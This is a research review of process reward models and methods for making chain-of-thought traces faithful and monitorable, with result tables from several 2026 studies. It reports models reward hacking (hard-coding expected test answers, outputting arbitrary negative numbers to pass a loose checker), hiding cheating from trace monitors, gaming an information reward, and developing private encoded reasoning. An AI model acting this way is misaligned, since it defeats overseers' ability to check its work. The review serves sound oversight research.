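| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Most common answer | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
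| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |

Uesato and colleagues count imitating human solutions as process supervision because the model learns from every line. Most of the improvement came from this imitation and from using a reward model of either kind. Replacing the outcome reward model with a PRM lowered the share only from 4.4% to 3.5%. The two checkers disagreed by much more than that, since the 3.5% would be 0.5% if both had to find an error and 6.5% if one was enough. The PRM was also trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, so more labels might have helped.

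The outcome reward model did well because it had effectively learned to grade steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In the formula, this means $b$ is low, so the answer is strong evidence about the steps.

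The measure itself also has a drawback, because it counts wrong steps only in solutions with right answers. The mistakes it counts therefore did not stop the model from reaching the right answer. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day and then 6 by 2 to get 12, which is right, but it explained the second multiplication by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Correcting that sentence would improve the trace but probably not change the calculation.

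Wrong answers also became rarer, but only fell from 16.6% to 14.1% between the third and last rows of the table, which suggests that step feedback did not greatly improve the reasoning that models need. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which none of the models had trained on, every model got 60% to 70% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of feedback.

Process supervision did help the researchers decide when to trust an answer. They let the models decline the 30% of problems where the reward model was least confident. This cut the error rate about fivefold for models trained on human solutions, compared with threefold for the model trained on answer checks. Steps with fewer errors may have given the reward model better evidence, though Uesato and colleagues say this needs more study.

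They also make an argument for process supervision that does not require traces to be faithful. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, an action earns no extra reward if it later changes their preferences. They did not test this argument, which holds only if the ratings do not depend on outcomes. PRMs trained on automatic labels lose this advantage because those labels depend on outcomes.

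Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace may not reflect a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in its activations.

### Step scores as a filter

*Beyond Correctness* studies lucky answers, which are right despite flawed reasoning. In a sample of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude judged that 26.28% of those with right answers contained flawed reasoning. One example asks for the smallest number of weighings that will find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution gives the right answer, 2, but it weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, two pairs that would not balance even if all four coins were genuine.

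The researchers tried two ways of using a PRM to discourage such solutions during reinforcement learning. One added the average step score to the reward for a right answer. The other used the answer check as the only reward and applied the filter described earlier. The model wrote extra solutions, and the filter kept the correct ones with the highest step scores. In one version, the filter also removed wrong solutions with high step scores.

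| Average accuracy on five mathematics tests | Answer check only | Step scores added | Filter on right answers | Filter on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores made all three models worse. The Qwen models wrote long, repetitive steps that raised the average score. In earlier experiments, models' rewards had similarly risen without a gain in accuracy. With the filter, a wordy wrong solution gets no reward, and the PRM only affects which solutions the model learns from.

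The filter is still fairly weak. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, but dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. The flawed share of the solutions that remained would be

$$\frac{0.2628 \times (1 - 0.6588)}{0.5} \approx 0.18$$

Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of correct test answers from the model trained with the filter and 8% from the model trained on answer checks alone. If these figures are comparable with the original 26%, answer checks account for most of the reduction.

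Claude checked the text for logical and arithmetic errors in this audit, although the paper describes it as a measure of faithfulness. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring what the steps do. The researchers restarted solutions from each intermediate step and counted how often the continuations reached the right answer. The filtered model's steps did better on all five tests, which suggests they were more useful, but a model that is better at finishing solutions would also score higher.

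### Checking steps against a document

In the document-based tasks of *GRACE*, checking only the final answer would often reward traces that contain wrong steps. People labelled a set of traces that automated judges had found hard to grade. Of the traces with at least one step that the document did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

These are the average step scores for faithfulness to the document, according to one of the two judge models:

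| Model size | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Training with task reward alone led to a drop in the smallest model, a smaller drop in the largest, and no drop in the middle one. Training with the PRM led to a large gain over the untrained model only for the smallest.

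The same judge, Qwen3.5-27B, had helped label the PRM's training data, so some of the gain may come from the models learning to produce reasoning that this judge rates highly. That would not explain why their answers also improved. With the PRM, the smallest model's score rose from 53.5 to 56.0 on logic questions and from 39.1 to 40.1 on questions that combine facts from several passages.

As the paper notes, a step can be faithful to the document without reflecting how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might settle on an answer from memory and then find sentences in the document that support it, and the PRM would approve every step.

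### Gains without any step grading

If rewarding correct answers already encourages the steps that matter, traces might become more informative without anyone grading them. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* by rewarding two small reasoning models only for correct answers and formatting.

The researchers measured monitorability mainly by planting hints and having another model read the traces. The score is the share of hint-driven answers the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly clears. Catching 80% and clearing 70% gives a score of 0.56.

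| Training data | Gain in the first 300 training steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These gains are somewhat inflated, because they compare the best point in each period with the starting model or the earlier peak. They also vary a lot with the training data. Training one of the models on science alone clearly lowered its score on code questions. Instruction-following data, in which responses must meet stated constraints, helped most, even when the researchers added it after other training. Getting better at the tasks did not reliably make a model easier to monitor.

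In versions with higher scores, the reasoning and the answer both attended more to the prompt, while the answer often attended less to the reasoning. The gains therefore do not seem to come from a stronger reliance on the trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give a "false sense of monitorability". The hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often even if its reasoning does not drive its answer.

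A second test eases this worry for the larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. On most tasks, versions of the model with higher monitorability scores also did better on this test. The two measures agreed less consistently for the smaller model.

The two small models were less monitorable on graduate-level science than on easier science questions, and on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones. The argument about necessary steps seems to imply the opposite, because harder problems should need more written work. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent with that argument, as it did seem to work out more of its answers in the trace on harder questions.

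Xiong and colleagues suggest that when a problem is beyond a model, it may rely on the hint without saying so. This fits the argument if the steps must be within the model's ability as well as necessary. A small model that cannot solve a graduate science problem even with written work has little to use except the hint. Training on problems that were too hard also produced a much lower average score than training on easy ones (0.21 compared with 0.39), probably because the model found too few right answers to learn from.

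A developer could also reward the link between trace and answer directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a training stage that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's output, without labels or a monitor. This training improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, and in other models it made the trace more relevant to the final answer. However, a justification written to fit a settled answer also carries information about that answer, so this reward cannot guarantee faithfulness either.

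### Harder problems without written steps

Models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out their steps. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how this ability changes with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, reason better without written steps. Some architecture changes also improve this ability.

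Developers want lower perplexity, so models should need written steps less and less, even if nobody intends it. Pachocki and colleagues call reasoning without written steps an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a large recent jump in the mathematics that models can do without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models the institute had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening,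 some faster than they had anticipated.

The 40 and 6 minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how much the models compute. A model that can solve a problem without writing out steps may also still use the steps when it does write them. When numbers in its steps were altered, GPT-3.5 followed them to wrong answers even on school word problems. But solving a 40-minute problem used to be strong evidence that a model did some of its reasoning in the trace, and it no longer is for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

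If a model can multiply 4,738 by 6,295 internally, training it to restore a missing zero in its written steps may only tidy the text. A developer can check for this by asking for the answer with no working. If the model already gets it right, better steps can barely improve its accuracy, and grading them mostly trains how the model presents its work.

Step grading is more useful on longer problems. Hashim notes that even the most advanced models cannot solve a complex problem in one go, so they have to write down some of the work. But those solutions are harder to grade, as Mittal and Arike found when judge models had to search whole solutions for errors.

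## Can a grader be given evidence beyond the text?

When the calculating model and the remembering model write the same lines, a grader that sees only those lines must give both the same score. To tell them apart, it needs evidence about the models themselves, such as how each one answers when part of the prompt is missing. Several recent training methods are meant to use such evidence. Some have made models much more likely to disclose particular influences on their answers, but a model could satisfy any of these methods without being fully faithful.

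### Warning the reward model

Ferreira and colleagues reran their model on each prompt with the cue removed. If the answer changed, they added a confession to the original response before the reward model scored it. In Math Book, where the prompt contains a forbidden solution, the confession was "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." They didn't need to retrain the reward model, because it already gave lower scores to responses containing an admission of breaking the instructions.

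They tried two rules for when to add the confession. The broad rule added it whenever the model's answers with and without the cue differed. The narrow rule added it only if the model gave the right or stereotyped answer with the cue and a different kind of answer without it. The narrow rule ignores some changes that happen by chance, but it requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

This lets a grader penalize undisclosed use, which the grader in the earlier solution-sheet example could not do. The table shows the share of explanations that were unfaithful after preference training, for single responses.

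| | BiasQA, Gemma-based reward model | BiasQA, Llama-based | Math Book, Gemma-based | Math Book, Llama-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confession added | 20.8% | 13.2% | 27.2% | 25.7% |
| Broad rule | 10.7% | 8.0% | 28.3% | 24.5% |
| Narrow rule | 12.3% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% |

In BiasQA, the test of gender stereotypes, both rules cut the share substantially. They made little difference in Math Book, probably because the reward model weights correct answers so heavily there. It had given a higher score to a right answer that disclosed using the solution than to a wrong answer, so a copied answer would often still have won even if the copying was disclosed.

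The BiasQA result is not fully independent of the training, because training discouraged answers that changed when the profession was removed, and the researchers then measured unfaithfulness partly by counting such changes. A model could do well in training and on this measure by choosing the stereotyped pronoun even when the sentence says only "person". The method also adds the confession to every response whose answer changed, including those that had already admitted using the cue, so it rewards not using the cue more than admitting it.

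Its main practical weakness is that someone must know which cue to remove. Ferreira and colleagues suggest giving a language model a list of protected attributes to look for in each prompt, and having another model rewrite the prompt without them. That would save labour but still miss any influence not on the list.

### Filtering out reasoning after the answer is settled

*Drop the Act* targets performative reasoning with a filter called ProFIL. The researchers stop a base model after each step of its traces and ask it for an answer. They call the first step at which it answers correctly the commitment point, and label every later step performative. They train a probe to predict these labels from the base model's activations, then freeze both the probe and the base model.

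During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes a solution, and the frozen base model reads it. If the probe's average score for the solution is too high, the solution gets no reward, even if its answer is right.

An ordinary process reward model could not do this, because a step can be correct even when it comes after the model has committed to an answer. If a model could already answer 408 after the first line of Trace A, the other two lines would be correct but performative.

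The headline result is a reduction in performative reasoning of between 11% and 100%:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 72% |
| General knowledge | 1.6% | 0.8% | 50% |
| Using software tools | 52.7% | 46.8% | 11% |

The 100% reduction is a fall from three traces in 500 to none. Only the programming result is clearly larger than the margin of error, and the researchers did just one training run per condition. In programming, a GPT-4.1 judge that was not given the probe's scores also rated more of the filtered model's traces faithful (73%, compared with 49%). Penalising length alone raised the performative share to 37.4%.

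The filter may have reduced accuracy somewhat. At the end of training, the filtered model solved 18.3% of the programming problems and the ordinary one 21.4%, although the filtered model had reached a higher peak during training.

ProFIL reads the activations of a frozen model. Those activations depend only on the question and the text, so two models that write the same trace get the same score. If the probe instead read the activations of the model being trained, that model could learn to shift them and fool the probe without changing what it wrote. Freezing the scorer prevents this, but it also means the score uses no direct evidence about the model being trained.

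The researchers checked for evasion in two ways. They trained a new probe on the finished model's activations, and it found a similar drop in programming, from 29.0% to 6.9%. They also repeated the forced-answer test, and the original probe still separated performative traces from faithful ones perfectly. This is surprising because the probe had scored 0.928, where 1 is perfect, on held-out traces when it was new.

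A model can pass the filter by writing less. If the copying model wrote only that the coat cost £125, nothing would follow the commitment point, but the model would still not have mentioned the answer key. The filter also counts rechecking a correct answer as performative, although rechecking can be useful. *Drop the Act* acknowledges that forced answering shows when a correct answer becomes available, but not whether the visible reasoning caused it.

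### Rewarding traces that carry information about the output

Another approach, related to the training stage that Bakker and Anwar propose, rewards a trace for making the model's output more predictable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the conditional mutual information $I(O;Z \mid X)$, which measures how much the trace $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ for someone who already knows the question $X$.

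To estimate it, they have the model write 16 solutions to each question. The score for solution $i$ is

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

The first term uses the probability that the model gives this output after the output's own trace. The second uses the output's average probability across all 16 traces. Suppose there were four traces instead of 16, and the output had a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average would be 0.3, and the score would be log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 after every trace, the score would be zero. The researchers adjust the score for output length, cap it and add it to the reward for the task.

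This reward uses the trained model's own probabilities, so two models can get different scores for the same text. But it is uninformative on questions that a model always answers the same way. If all 16 solutions give the coat's price as £125, every trace predicts that output equally well and the score is close to zero, whether the model calculated the price or copied it.

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on tasks with loopholes, such as a mathematics task whose checker accepted any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model whenever a monitor that read each trace classified it as not cheating. This could teach a model to hide its cheating.

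| | Task reward only | Monitor reward added | Monitor and information rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programming:** solutions that cheat | 95.7% | 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Monitor's accuracy | 92.5% | 28.5% | 88.9% |
| **Mathematics:** solutions that cheat | 99.1% | 96.9% | 1.3% |
| Monitor's accuracy | 31.9% | 6.4% | 94.3% |
| **Formalising theorems:** solutions that cheat | 85.1% | 98.4% | 25.8% |
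| Monitor's accuracy | 16.0% | 0.8% | 51.2% |

The information reward reduced cheating a lot, probably because it works together with the monitor. If a model writes a sincere-looking solution and then outputs an unrelated negative number, its trace is uninformative. Announcing the number in advance makes the trace informative, but the monitor flags it. A model that solves the problem can produce an informative trace without being flagged.

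The figures are less informative about whether the monitor could catch the remaining cheating. So little was left that a monitor that cleared every solution would have been right 98.7% of the time in mathematics, 88.1% in programming and about 74% in formalising theorems. The actual monitor did about as well in programming and worse in the other two tasks. A separate judge rated the explanations more complete, especially in programming and formalisation, but it also read only the text.

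Traces can be misleading even when developers leave them ungraded. In the first column, nobody rewarded or penalised the traces, yet in two of the three tasks the models learned to write ordinary-looking reasoning followed by a cheating answer.

### Copied answers and private codes

A model could try to earn the information reward by repeating its answer throughout the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested for this by telling GPT-OSS 120B during training that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces stating the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information estimate was about a quarter higher. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces, including one where the model wrote that its answer "yields high MI" (mutual information).

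The researchers conclude that the gaming made no meaningful difference, because repeating an answer earns nothing if that answer is also predictable from the other traces. This argument is good for questions where the solutions all agree, but less convincing where they differ, since each trace could then name its own answer.

Private codes are a more serious problem. A model that can read its own code gets a high score for a trace that means nothing to anyone else. To test this, the researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model simple equations and rewarded it for solving them while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. They added the information reward in five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor. In three, it left out some steps or wrote mistakes that it then ignored. In the last, it wrote heavily encoded text and earned the highest information score of any run,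 but did badly at the equations.

Calculating the score with another model's probabilities would discourage codes that only the first model can decode. Anwar and colleagues suggest this but did not try it.

Their mathematics also shows why an informative trace can leave out what an overseer wants to know. Let $Y$ be a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Then

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y;Z \mid X)}_{\text{first part}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z \mid Y,X)}_{\text{second part}}$$

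The reward increases the total amount a trace reveals about the output, but the overseer needs the part about cheating. A trace could earn a good score by making clear how a program will be laid out and which functions it will use, without revealing that the program cheats.

### Predicting what the model would do otherwise

If a trace shows what determined an answer, it should help a reader predict how the answer would change under different conditions. Hase and Potts (2026) turn this into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their model answers a question with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, sees the question with the cue, along with the first model's trace and answer to it, and predicts the answer without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

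When a trace fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it up to ten times, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. Traces that always attribute the answer to the cue do not work, because the simulator would then predict changes that do not happen.

The copying model's derivation would fail this test if the model could not work out the coat's price without the key, because the simulator would read a sound calculation and predict £125 again.

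The method doesn't require the model to resist cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's doughnut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B noted the user's opinion but defended "no" on moral grounds. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then answered no.

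On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 12% of the cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. On general-knowledge questions, a score combining answers caught and answers correctly cleared rose by about 35 points. The gains extended to cues and subjects the model had not seen in training. For Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, the score on unfamiliar cues rose from 35% to 70%. A small version of the experiment on a 20-billion-parameter model cost about $6.25.

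Results were much weaker when the altered question was a new but related one, such as one about a different mixture of substances. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, a simulator that never saw the trace also improved, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict but its traces had not become more informative. Accuracy did not improve on a fifth dataset.

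Hase and Potts trained separate models for cues and for related questions, and found that improvement on one did not carry over to the other. When they moved the cue into the altered question, so that the model did not have it while writing its trace, the model guessed which cue to discuss. The training seems to teach models to report certain kinds of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

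A simulator can also predict a model's answers well from an inaccurate account of its computation. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would let a simulator predict its answer to almost any addition, even though Claude was adding in another way. And a model can make its traces more accurate by changing its behaviour to match them. Hase and Potts note that giving extra weight to the most helpful traces encourages a model to follow cues as well as to report their influence. They chose a weight that kept this influence roughly constant.

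### Making the answer pass through the trace

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. When a model writes its answer, it can draw on both the prompt and the trace, so training can strengthen a direct route from a hint in the prompt to the answer. They tried four ways of discouraging that route:

- *Update mask* hides the prompt from the answer while the algorithm calculates the change to the model.
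- *Gradient mask* lets the answer draw on the prompt but stops training from strengthening that connection.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

This avoids a limit of grading text, because the training procedure can make one network easier to reach than another that earns the same reward.

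In their code-repair task, the model learned to hard-code a table of the expected answers under every method. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the trace with ordinary training or Gradient mask, but with the other three methods it often appeared there, where a reader could see it. The pattern was the same for models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

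The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without any hints, then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient did not make the model follow the hints less often. When the model followed a hint, about 90% of its traces contained the hinted value, but this figure is not very informative because a trace that ends in the hinted answer will usually contain it anyway. Explicit mentions of the hint are a better sign, and they held steady under CoT Gradient but declined under ordinary training.

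These methods make the answer depend more on the trace, but the trace can still draw on the prompt. A model could copy £125 from the key into its derivation and present it as the result of a calculation. All the information used to produce the answer would then pass through the trace, but the trace would still misrepresent where the number came from, as Claude's cosine calculation did.

Jia and colleagues say their methods mainly make shortcuts visible and don't always remove them. They also describe their measures of information flow as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests. An advantage of their approach is that the reward doesn't depend on how faithful a model appears, so the model has no faithfulness score to optimize.

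### The right reasoning for the right reasons

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, also call for "rewarding the right reasoning for the right reasons", but in a different sense. Their method, PRISM, makes a process reward model better at rejecting wrong steps, but the model still scores only the text.

The PRISM paper found that process reward models (PRMs) accept too many plausible errors, partly because most of the steps in their training data are correct. PRISM trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps to score the correct one higher. On a benchmark of step errors, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

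They argue that this is a good trade for best-of-N. If a fraction $p$ of a model's solutions are right, and the grader accepts every right solution and a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then even with unlimited samples the chance of choosing a right solution is only

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

When 30% of solutions are correct, cutting $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises this limit from 46% to 68%. If the grader rejects some correct solutions, it only needs more samples.

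This would help against the adding model's mistake, but the copying model's derivation contains no wrong step to reject. One part of PRISM might even discourage candour. To create difficult examples, the researchers take a later step from a solution, such as stating the final root of a quadratic equation before simplifying, and label it a wrong continuation at an earlier point. A PRM trained on these examples may give a lower score to a model that honestly states a remembered answer first than to one that builds up to it. Agrawal and colleagues tested for correctness, so their results don't show whether this happens.

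### Does a faithfulness reward become a new target?

| Method | Evidence used | Extra work | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions added for the reward model | Whether the answer changes without the cue | A second response to each prompt, and a known cue | 8 billion parameters |
| ProFIL | A frozen model's activations as it reads the text | Training a probe, and one extra reading of each solution | 8 billion |
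| Information reward | The model's probability of giving an output after different traces | Scoring each output against 16 traces | 12 billion, or 120 billion in the gaming test |
| Simulation training | The model's answer to an altered question | A second answer, a simulator and rewriting | 235 billion |
| Changes to the update | None, since the reward stays the same | Small for some versions, but too costly for the two masks at 7 billion parameters | 12 billion |
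| PRISM | The text only | Retraining the PRM on existing labels | 7 billion |

Confessions, the information reward and simulation training use evidence about the model being trained, so they can distinguish between models that write the same text. But each measures something that usually accompanies faithfulness, such as predictability, and a model can learn to produce that without being faithful. So far the clearest examples of gaming are the repeated answers from GPT-OSS 120B and the private code that the small model developed. In both cases the researchers had set out to provoke gaming, and the code ruined the small model's performance. More capable models might be able to use such a code and still perform well.

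The methods have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. A separate simulator could not use a private code, for instance, and a change to the update could discourage silent shortcuts that nobody had thought to turn into a cue. Jia and colleagues point out that their changes are compatible with methods that alter the reward, but none of these studies tests combining them.

Once a developer trains on one of these signals, a better score on it is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. Hase and Potts found a clear case of this with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B learned to get a perfect score from the simulator on its training questions, but on new questions with the same kinds of cue, its score rose only from 53% to 57%.
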